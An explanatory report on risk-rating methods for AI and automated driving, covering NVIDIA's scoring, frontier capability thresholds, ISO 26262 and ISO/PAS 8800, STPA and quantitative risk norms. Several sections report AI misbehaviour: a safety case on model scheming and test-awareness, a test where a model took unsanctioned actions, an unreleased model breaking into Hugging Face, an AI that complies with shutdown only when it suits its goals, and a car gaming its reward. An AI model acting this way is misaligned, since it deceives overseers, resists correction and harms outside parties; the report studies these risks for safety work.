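NVIDIA starts by giving each model a category from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and keeps the highest of the three. A frontier model gets a 5 because it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities. An independent committee must approve its detailed assessment. Backup systems don't lower the category, but a team can lower it from 5 to 4 by testing the model in a well-defined domain and then technically restricting it to that domain. Simkin and colleagues, like Khlaaf, see the open-ended domain as the main difficulty in assessing such models.

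In the detailed assessment, each hazard gets a score from 1 to 64. They define risk in terms of likelihood, severity and the "ability to be controlled or detected (controllability)", and then give two formulas:

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Controllability appears in the definition, but observability takes its place in the formula. The second formula splits the terms of the first into parts, which have these values:

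| Term | Part | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Severity | Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Severity | Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Observability | Detectability | Easily detected 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
| Observability | Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

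Replacing controllability with observability changes the result. A hazard with the highest score in every row gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the developer adds a watermark that makes the model's text easy to identify, detectability falls from 2 to 0.5 and the hazard's score falls to 4 × 4 × 2.5 = 40. But the watermark only helps readers who check for it. It does nothing for a reader who has already believed a false story and acted on it, just as a warning does nothing for a driver who hears it too late.

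Neither part of the severity score measures how bad the harm is. An assistant that instantly and permanently deletes somebody's holiday photographs gets the maximum severity of 4, while medical advice that gradually causes permanent liver damage gets 2.5. Speed of onset is also closer to controllability than to severity, because it determines how long people have to react. Simkin and colleagues list human oversight as a way to slow a hazard's onset, so in their scheme a supervisor lowers the severity score.

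NVIDIA's example is a model that can spread disinformation when users send it adversarial prompts. It scores 49 before mitigation and 5 after the developer blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a watermark. No combination of the permitted values gives 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. The example is only a template, so the 49 may be a placeholder, but readers can't use it to check how NVIDIA applies the formula.

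Simkin and colleagues write that the exact quantity of a risk gives little insight and that relative levels across models and types of risk are far more valuable. However, multiplied class numbers are least reliable for ranking hazards. The likelihood score, for example, runs only from 1 to 4, so making a hazard a thousand times rarer can divide its risk score by at most four.

### Deciding how rigorous a safety case must be

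A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the model's developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports how six outside reviewers examined the argument over three months.

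The reviewers followed the approach of car engineers, who use the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) to decide how strong the evidence should be. They found no such analysis in DeepMind's safety case, so they rated severity, exposure and controllability themselves.

- They put severity at the highest level of any recognised scale, because DeepMind's own subject is severe harm.
- Exposure depends on what DeepMind means by "internal deployment". If the term covers all of Google, about 185,000 employees could use the model, and it could affect products with billions of users. Even if it covers only DeepMind, the reviewers consider exposure substantial.
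- They found no basis for assuming that people could control the event. Scheming is covert by definition, DeepMind describes its oversight only in outline, and human reviewers may trust the model too readily or tire of false alarms.

The reviewers concluded that the case is highly critical. They wrote that comparable ratings in cars or aircraft would require a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, diverse evidence and independent assessment. They judged that DeepMind's case falls short of this, as does the field in general.

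Of the three attempts, this one makes the best use of the ratings. It doesn't need a frequency, which nobody has for scheming, and it sets a requirement for one event instead of ranking many. Car engineers assume the failure when they rate a hazard, however unlikely they think it is. Assuming that the model schemes follows the same practice, though it may look circular in a case meant to show that the model can't scheme.

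The exposure rating is weaker. Under ISO 26262, exposure would be something like the share of the model's working time in which it can change a system that many people depend on. The reviewers instead look mainly at how many people and systems the model could reach. A failure is worse if three billion people use the product, so the number of users belongs under severity. The reviewers also don't assign classes such as E3 or E4, so another team would have no threshold to apply.

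They had trouble with severity too, because the safety case doesn't define severe harm. In a related paper, DeepMind describes it as harm consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. The permanent destruction of humanity would clearly qualify, but a fatal self-driving car crash wouldn't, since fatal crashes happen regularly. DeepMind leaves the threshold between them open because it thinks society, not a company, should set it.

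That position is reasonable, since ISO/IEC Guide 51 also bases tolerable risk on the values of society. The reviewers reply that society has reached no consensus and that nobody can review a safety claim without knowing what harm it covers. They adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind could have stated a provisional figure, because setting a threshold for one safety case doesn't settle how much harm society should accept.

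### Thresholds based on capability

The largest developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide what safeguards a model needs. A threshold describes something dangerous that a model could do. When tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, or is close, the developer applies stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, dates the first such policy to September 2023 and lists twelve developers that have since published one.

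OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. It names Astra as the first model to reach that level. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Firefox's maker classed as high in severity. This is strong evidence of what the model can do, but not of how often anyone will use it to cause harm.

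Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added "tracked" capability levels in some areas. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 also tied safeguards to levels of capability. Its third level required safeguards that would make realistic attackers highly unlikely to get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic issued a new version of the policy in February 2026.

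Like the ASIL, the approach leaves out the failure rate. But the ASIL includes exposure and controllability, so the same fault can get a different level in a different situation. A capability threshold stays the same whether the developer gives the model to ten vetted researchers or to the public. The developer considers access later, when it chooses safeguards.

### Why developers leave probability out

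Developers can't calculate a rate for AI-assisted pandemics because none has been recorded, and they want to act before one happens. They can test in advance whether a model can do something dangerous, but not how many people will try to misuse it. Cybersecurity engineers in the car industry rate how feasible an attack is for much the same reason.

Likelihood still has a small role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The "plausible" criterion works like the old military phrase "worst credible mishap". It excludes far-fetched dangers but doesn't distinguish a danger expected once in ten years from one expected once in ten thousand.

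A lack of data can also lead developers to opposite decisions. OpenAI considers some capabilities so dangerous that it prepares for them without a measured rate. Cohere leaves autonomous AI systems out of its framework, partly because studies of their likelihood are immature. This is risky because Cohere is treating missing evidence about frequency as a reason to do less, even where severity could be extreme.

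The most detailed criticism comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. None of the developers expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. Several did say what they count as severe, but their figures differ widely.

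| Who set the limit | Harm to people | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI, for misuse | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion |
| The external reviewers of DeepMind's case | More than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion |
| DeepMind | No figure | No figure |

An attack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would exceed xAI's limit but fall far below OpenAI's. On the car scale, a single death is enough for the top rating, S3, and all of these limits are well above that.

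Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer without a stated risk tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it accepts. But outsiders can't see that tolerance or tell when the developer relaxes it. The versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that they assessed also let the companies consider competitors' practices when deciding whether safeguards are adequate. If one competitor lowers its standards, the others may lower theirs, and the total risk could rise even though each company considers its own contribution small.

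A calculation with invented figures shows what a probability would add. Suppose 200 people a year try to use a model to plan an attack, safeguards stop 99% of them, and 1% of the rest succeed. The expected number of attacks is

200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02 per year,

or one in 50 years. If the safeguards stop only 90% of the attempts, it is one in five years. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so the threshold doesn't reveal the difference.

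But a developer would have to guess how many people try and how many succeed. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the first result could be anything from two attacks a year to one every 5,000 years. The developers are right that a figure like this can't support a decision by itself. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, proposes a compromise in which developers use numerical estimates where they can model a risk and describe scenarios systematically where the uncertainty is too large. The group adds that risk modelling shows what danger a system poses, not only whether a harmful capability exists.

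The disagreement is easier to resolve for safeguards than for attacks. A developer can measure how often test attackers get past its safeguards without knowing how many real attackers there are. It could commit to a limit, such as fewer than one successful attempt in 100, and outsiders could check whether it met that limit. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that had set a measurable limit of this kind. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that it is very unclear what level of assurance would satisfy OpenAI's requirements for safeguards against misuse.

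The SaferAI scores cover only what companies have written, not what they do, and they measure the frameworks against an ideal that SaferAI helped to define. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the developer that came third. Anthropic's score applies to the May 2025 version of its framework, and OpenAI's framework may soon change too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

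### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, defines risk in nearly the same way as ISO/IEC Guide 51, by combining how likely harm is with how severe it would be. The Act has additional rules for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, rights or society.

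Developers of these models can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, they are expected to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may use a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and the estimate doesn't have to be numerical, so an entry such as "unlikely" with "high impact" can be enough.

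The code requires companies to estimate a probability but is less demanding about how they use the estimate. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to define tiers based on a model's capabilities, and they may also include risk estimates in the definitions. A company can therefore still base its decision mainly on a capability threshold. Even so, requiring the estimate brings current practice closer to the Act's definition of risk.

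Companies also have to work with more than one definition of severe harm. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for the EU code and a Californian law on frontier models. OpenAI notes there that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone comparing two of the company's risk ratings first has to check that both refer to the same harm.

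### From a test rate to a frequency in use

Evaluators can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that a model took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%) with its safeguards switched off. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 4% to 15%.

This rate is a frequency per run, under the conditions of the test. To estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use, a company also has to know how often its model meets similar conditions:

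actions per year = tasks per year × share of tasks with similar conditions × rate per run

Suppose a company gives the model a million tasks a year, and 0.1% of them offer an opportunity like the one in the test. Without safeguards, the company should expect 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.08 = 80 unsanctioned actions a year. If 5% of the tasks do, it should expect 4,000. Given the uncertainty in the test result, the first figure could be anywhere from 40 to 150. That range is much narrower than the gap between 80 and 4,000, so the company would learn more from studying its own tasks than from running the test more times.

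Even this count of unsanctioned actions doesn't measure harm, because some of the actions may be trivial and others serious, and somebody may notice in time to undo them. The company still has to rate severity and controllability, and it can't assume that a human supervisor will catch most of the dangerous actions.

Safeguards should lower the rate, but nobody can calculate by how much from runs with them switched off. If they stop 95% of unsanctioned actions, the expected number falls from 80 a year to 4. The company has to measure that percentage, which takes many runs. If it repeated the 122 runs with safeguards on and saw no unsanctioned actions, it could conclude only that the rate is below about 2.5%, with 95% confidence.

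A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The external review notes that DeepMind acknowledges this possibility for its own evaluations. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate is too low. A test scenario can also give the model a much stronger incentive to misbehave than ordinary work does, so 8% is a poor estimate for all tasks, though it can still be a good one for tasks that resemble the test.

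Test runs can themselves cause harm if the model can reach systems outside the test. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this incident as one reason to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training. A developer that counts exposure only from release would leave out all earlier runs.

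## Whether the four ratings are enough for learned systems

The argument for keeping the ratings as they are is based on examples like a car braking fully on a clear motorway. The driver behind has the same time to react, and the crash would be just as violent, whether a wire has shorted or a learned detector has mistaken a bridge for a lorry.

Engineers rate hazardous events at the level of the whole vehicle, and the definitions of severity, exposure and controllability don't mention causes. If a learned model replaces a programmed component, the argument goes, the three ratings and the ASIL stay the same, and only the way the team shows that the design meets that ASIL has to change. A frequency rating is harder to defend, because a learned model's failure rate is difficult to measure, but ISO 26262 doesn't rate frequency.

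An early study gives this argument some support. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) identifies five areas of the standard that machine learning affects, only one of which concerns hazard identification. It concludes that a fault such as a bad training set can have only one kind of effect, a wrong output for some input. Most software failures take the same form, so the paper finds no need for a different failure analysis. Development methods are a bigger problem, because code walk-throughs need adapting for a neural network that nobody can read, and a rule against reusing variable names does not apply to one.

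### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) largely follows this argument. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so a team already has the ASIL or the acceptance criterion when it starts on the AI component.

The document then covers the component's whole life. The right-hand column below applies its main stages to a pedestrian detector.

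| Stage | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Define the range of images the detector must handle, and set a limit on misses at each distance |
| Data | Specify the dataset, and analyse how gaps in it could lead to harm |
| Design | Choose measures such as a second detector of a different type |
| Testing | Test the detector alone and then within the larger system, in simulation and on real roads |
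| Safety analysis | Trace the errors found in testing to their causes |
| Operation | Collect data from the fleet, review the safety argument regularly, and validate and approve each retrained version |

ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for the document to prescribe in detail how to reach an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to build an assurance argument for each project, in which they explain why their evidence is sufficient.

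This change in method is significant because an ASIL consists mostly of the methods and checks it requires. Without a settled list of techniques for learned models, the same rating gives a team less guidance. Two teams with the same ASIL may do quite different amounts of work, and each has to persuade its reviewers that the work was enough.

The document may soon change. ISO already lists it as due for revision, although the first edition came out only in December 2024.

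### Gaps in the list of hazardous events

A team can rate only the events it has listed. For an ordinary function such as headlights, the list is manageable because drivers expect the function to do only a few things. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, argue that the number of relevant situations for an automated driving system is practically infinite unless its operational design domain is very limited.

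The missing situation can be ordinary. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated car that must stop when a pedestrian is near a marked crossing. A pedestrian crosses the road between the car and the crossing, too far from the crossing for the rule to apply, so the car keeps its speed and hits her. The car has followed its specification exactly, but the people who wrote it hadn't considered a pedestrian crossing there.

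Learned models can also behave in ways that engineers wouldn't think to list. Salay and colleagues describe a car trained with rewards and penalties, including one for driving too close to other vehicles. The car learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it can't register how close it is. They argue that such a hazard still fits ISO 26262 because engineers can trace it to a fault in the reward, but engineers can do this only after someone has found the hazard.

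Hazards are much easier to list than all the situations in which they could hurt somebody. A car can brake, steer or accelerate too much, too little, too early or too late, and a learned model adds no new basic errors. A team can therefore list "fails to brake for a pedestrian" without knowing which images will cause it. But exposure and controllability depend on the situation, so rating them requires the harder list.

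### What counts as a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, which are hard to identify when a training set replaces a specification. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could fully specify how to recognise a pedestrian, but a partial specification is possible. For example, developers could state that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall and use this to reject some false detections.

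The difficulty mostly disappears at the vehicle level. If a car hits a pedestrian it had room to avoid, everyone can agree that it behaved wrongly, regardless of what the correct output for each image was.

However, the cause still decides whether the event gets an ASIL, since a miss that counts as a performance limit falls under ISO 21448 instead. This is a flaw in the argument for leaving everything as it is, and it affects learned models more than other parts because their errors are harder to classify.

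### A planner that changes its own ratings

Warg and colleagues use the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. A team assessing this fault can estimate how often a human driver needs to brake harder than that, but for an automated car, this depends on the speed and the distance from other road users that its planner chooses.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, and the car needs half a second to start braking.

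| | At 50 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Braking needed to stop in time | 5.3 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
| Result with the faulty brakes | Hits her at about 25 km/h | Stops in time |
| Time until the car would reach her without braking | 1.8 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

The lower speed reduces exposure because the car less often needs the braking it has lost. It improves controllability because the pedestrian has more time to step back. It also reduces severity. If she steps out only 12 metres ahead, the car with faulty brakes hits her at about 9 km/h instead of 44 km/h.

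The team could therefore give the brakes a low ASIL because the planner drives cautiously. But the planner can allow for weak brakes only if it has information about them, and a learned planner may drive less cautiously in conditions that were rare in its training. Warg and colleagues warn that treating situations as a fixed input can make the safety argument circular.

The team can avoid the circle within the existing scheme by rating the brakes as if the car always drove at the highest speed its domain allows, and making the planner's caution a separate safety requirement. However, the brakes may then end up better than they need to be. Warg and colleagues object to fixed assumptions for this reason. Snow and running pedestrians are common at some times and places and rare at others, and a car with reliable information about its surroundings could adjust to them.

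### Updates to the model

Salay and colleagues note that retraining can produce a structurally different model even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier assessment. The ratings usually stay the same, though. False braking, for example, is as dangerous with version 12 of a detector as with version 11, so the team can keep the ASIL but has to replace its evidence.

If an update to the planner makes the car follow one second behind other vehicles instead of two, the car spends more of its time in situations where a late reaction causes a crash. A team can record the speeds, distances and routes that its ratings assume, and check each update against them. This takes little work and would catch changes that a test of the detector alone would miss.

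### Strength of controls in place of likelihood

Some critics want to change the ratings themselves. Leveson argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that nobody can accurately predict the likelihood of software or human errors, especially before a design exists. She also rejects the usual substitute, levels of rigour in software development, which she says have no scientific basis because rigorous coding does not correct flawed requirements. If she is right, the ASIL's problem applies to conventional software as well as learned models.

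Her matrix keeps severity but replaces likelihood with the strength of the controls that a design could include. The team works out how each hazard could arise and ranks the best available control for each cause. The examples below apply her ranks to a car that brakes unnecessarily under bridges.

| Rank | Type of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongest | Eliminate the cause by design | Give the detector no power to brake fully |
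| 2 | Make the cause rarer, or control it, by design | Train the detector on more images of bridges |
| 3 | Detect the problem and limit its effects | Cancel the braking unless a radar confirms the obstacle |
| 4, weakest | Rely on training and procedures | Teach drivers to override the braking |

A team can use this scheme early in a project and without failure data. But the order of the ranks doesn't suit learned models well. More training images of bridges might help very little, while a radar check, which engineers can test, may stop nearly all false braking. The scheme also gives a common cause and a rare one the same rank if the same type of control applies to both.

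Leveson acknowledges that the ranking may be too simple and that it assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely. She considers the ranking more reasonable than inventing probabilities or applying old failure rates to new designs.

Leveson's evidence comes from two defence projects. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, and the only safeguards it considered were redundant hardware and rigorous software development. Her method found realistic ways the information could be lost. It also found hazards that could arise without any component failing, such as the crew being confused about which mode the automation was in. In the other project, the navy relied on the official assessment of a new vessel and ignored the alternative analysis. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear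 submarine, in a way that resembled one of the scenarios in that analysis. Leveson calls the evidence anecdotal, and it supports searching for scenarios more than it supports ranking controls.

One flaw she lists in ordinary matrices is that their ordinal scales cannot be used for calculation. Yet her team compared designs for NASA space missions using weighted averages of scores for severity and ease of mitigation, and the same objection applies to those averages. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis she supervised at MIT, develops the idea into an alternative to the MIL-STD-882E matrix, replacing probability with the effectiveness of mitigation.

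### Hazard analysis by control structure

Leveson finds her scenarios with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which describes a system as controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback that pass between them. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete.

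An STPA analyst starts by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control structure. Next, the analyst lists unsafe control actions, which are commands that are missing when needed, given when not needed, given at the wrong time, or continued for the wrong length of time. For the car, these are failing to brake for a pedestrian, braking for nothing, braking too late, and releasing the brakes too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each could happen. None of this requires a correct output for every image, so the method suits learned detectors.

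Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to people losing control of AI systems. They model a human controller who supervises a process containing an AI and can order a shutdown. In one scenario, the AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it complies with the shutdown only when that doesn't interfere with its goals. People can also lose control because they process information more slowly than the AI, or depend on it so much that they are reluctant to switch it off. The paper collects such scenarios in a table that operators can use as prompts when analysing their own systems.

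Barrett and colleagues cover only one simple control loop, and only while the system is operating. They leave out groups of AI agents and systems that modify their own training. They did not compare STPA with other methods, and they note that no hazard analysis method can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

The table also contains no ratings, so an operator who finds fifty scenarios still has to decide which to deal with first. STPA therefore helps to list hazardous events but can't replace the ratings. A carmaker can use both, and an annex to ISO/PAS 8800 contains a worked STPA example.

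### A frequency budget for each level of harm

Warg and colleagues propose a larger change. Their quantitative risk norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of harm. The team then divides all possible incidents into types, such as collisions with a pedestrian below 10 km/h, and gives each type a maximum frequency of its own. For every class of harm j, the contributions from all incident types k must stay within the limit:

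Σ f(j, k) < acceptable frequency of j

The figures below are invented, except for the percentages of slow collisions that cause light injuries (70%) and moderate ones (30%), which come from an example in the paper. All figures are per billion hours of driving.

| Collision with a pedestrian | Collisions allowed | Light injuries | Moderate or severe injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 300 | 210 | 90 | 0 |
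| From 10 to 70 km/h | 80 | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | | 242 | 130 | 8 |
| Limit | | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

This allocation fails because it allows too many moderate or severe injuries. The team could correct it by allowing fewer than 200 slow collisions. The team then sets a safety goal for each incident type, such as keeping slow collisions with pedestrians below that rate. The norm can also cover near misses, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h.

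The approach answers several objections to the present scheme. The incident types can cover every possible collision by definition, so the list of goals has no gaps even if nobody has thought of every situation. The planner can reduce risk in whatever way works, because the goals don't assume a fixed exposure. The approach also removes the need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Warg and colleagues define the car's function as driving safely from one place to another, so any dangerous behaviour is a departure from it, and the same budget covers worn parts, software flaws and sensor limits.

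It also requires engineers to add up risks. Under ISO 26262, a safety goal rated ASIL A may depend on thousands of software elements, each developed to ASIL A, without anyone calculating their combined chance of failure.

The weakness is that testing alone can hardly show that a car meets a limit as low as ten deaths per billion hours. The engineers who design the car also still have to find the dangerous situations. Somebody has to set the limits, and Warg and colleagues admit that an explicit number of permitted deaths may be controversial. The totals also don't determine who bears the risk. A team could meet its limit for deaths while assigning all the permitted deaths to collisions with children, which Warg and colleagues consider unacceptable.

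*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) connects the norm to the design by dividing the average time between encounters with pedestrians by the minimum average time the norm allows between accidents. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 2,000 hours, and the norm allows one collision at a given speed in 100 million hours, the car may hit at most one in 50,000 of these pedestrians at that speed. The calculation uses exposure again, but at a stage where engineers can revise it without changing the safety goal.

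Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues go further in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* by having the car check the norm while driving. The check accounts for the car's capabilities, the conditions and the ways other road users could help avoid a crash. This suits a planner whose choices change all the ratings at once, but it works only if the car assesses its capabilities correctly.

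A company can use both a budget and an ASIL. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts with numerical estimates and maps them to classes of severity, exposure and controllability, which give the ASIL. According to the paper, if the risk is too high, changing the definition of the product usually has the largest effect. In the example above, that could mean limiting the car to 30 km/h.

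### Stating the risk explicitly

Salem and colleagues object that an ASIL does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how much each safety measure reduces it. Engineers can make up for this with ordinary cars because they know from experience that the usual measures have worked, but nobody has that experience with driverless cars.

Under the Risk Management Core framework, the team writes down both the actual and the accepted risk, and repeats the process until the actual risk is below the accepted risk. The framework also separates how much a safety measure reduces risk when it works from how likely it is to work, while an ASIL merges the two.

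The team begins with dangers in the behaviour it has specified, such as the rule that overlooks a pedestrian away from the crossing. Once that risk is acceptable, it adds the risk from departures from the specification, such as a detector that misses her. The sum has to stay below the limit:

risk from specified behaviour + risk from deviations < acceptable risk

This covers malfunctions and specification errors in one assessment, so the team can rate an event without first deciding which standard it falls under.

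Salem and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a fleet of 1,000 automated vans in Berlin. Each van drives 22 hours a day, and the fleet kills one pedestrian a year at a crossing, which is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per driving hour. For human drivers, they use one such death in Berlin in six years and about 359 million driving hours a year, which gives 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per driving hour. The vans' death rate is about 270 times as high, so they fail the comparison.

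The printed calculation contains a mistake. It gives Berlin's annual mileage as 8.623 million kilometres, which would produce only 359,000 driving hours at the stated average speed of 24 km/h. With that figure, the vans would be almost four times safer than human drivers. The mileage is probably the misprint, since it would mean less than three kilometres a year for each resident. Stating the risk explicitly lets readers find errors like this, which would be much harder with only an ASIL.

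The figures for the vans are assumptions, and Salem and colleagues don't claim they are valid estimates. The framework also starts from a catalogue of scenarios and excludes the risk from any scenarios missing from it. That is a serious limit for learned models, since a precise total can be badly wrong if the catalogue has gaps.

### Safety as more than a low total

Many companies aim to show that their driverless cars are safer than human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a positive risk balance and notes that the comparison is usually based on death rates. It adds that a credible target should also account for how the risk is distributed, including whether pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are worse off.

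Suppose human drivers kill 100 people over a certain distance, 20 of them pedestrians, and driverless cars kill 70 over the same distance, 40 of them pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths double, and the pedestrians didn't choose to travel in these cars.

Philip Koopman and William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a system is safe only if it meets all its safety constraints. A low total risk can be one constraint. Others can limit the risk to any individual, limit exposure to a particular pattern of risk, or cover problems that are hard to express as risk. Under this definition, a car that repeatedly passes stopped school buses could be unsafe even if it has hurt nobody and has a better overall record than human drivers.

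The ratings in ISO 26262 are less open to this criticism than a target for total deaths. The team rates each hazardous event and must meet a safety goal for each one, so it can't make up for leaving a school bus unprotected by reducing motorway crashes. But the ratings don't record who would be harmed, and two events with the same ASIL may harm very different people.

The proposal makes it harder to decide what to do when constraints conflict. A car that brakes more readily for pedestrians may be hit from behind more often, and there may be no setting that satisfies both limits. Somebody also has to choose the constraints. A rule such as "never pass a stopped school bus" still needs a frequency, because a learned detector will miss some buses and no test can demonstrate a rate of zero. Koopman and Widen's proposal therefore mostly supplements the usual ratings.

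### Machinery and medical devices

Machine builders have kept their risk assessment method but limited where it applies. ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) explains how to use the ISO 12100 risk assessment for machines with machine learning, provided that the machine acts within specified limits. It doesn't cover safety controls that use AI, or machines designed to go beyond such limits with unpredictable effects. The argument for keeping the ratings is strong within that scope, but the report doesn't address the hardest cases.

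The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee, at the time of sale, from the ways a machine is intended to change its own behaviour. If a warehouse robot learns faster routes, for example, the manufacturer has to consider the routes and speeds it may learn later as well as those it starts with. Safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour also need an assessment by an outside body. Manufacturers can still use the same four ratings, but they have to apply them to a range of future behaviour and may not foresee all of it.

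AAMI/BSI 34971 is guidance for medical device makers on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the standard's process, including its ratings of severity and probability, and adds examples of what can go wrong, such as biased data and users who trust the output too much. These examples help makers identify hazards, but the guidance adds no new way to estimate probability.

The US Food and Drug Administration deals with model updates separately. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The maker of a fracture detector could retrain it on images from new scanners under such a plan, but extending it from wrists to ankles would normally need a new application.
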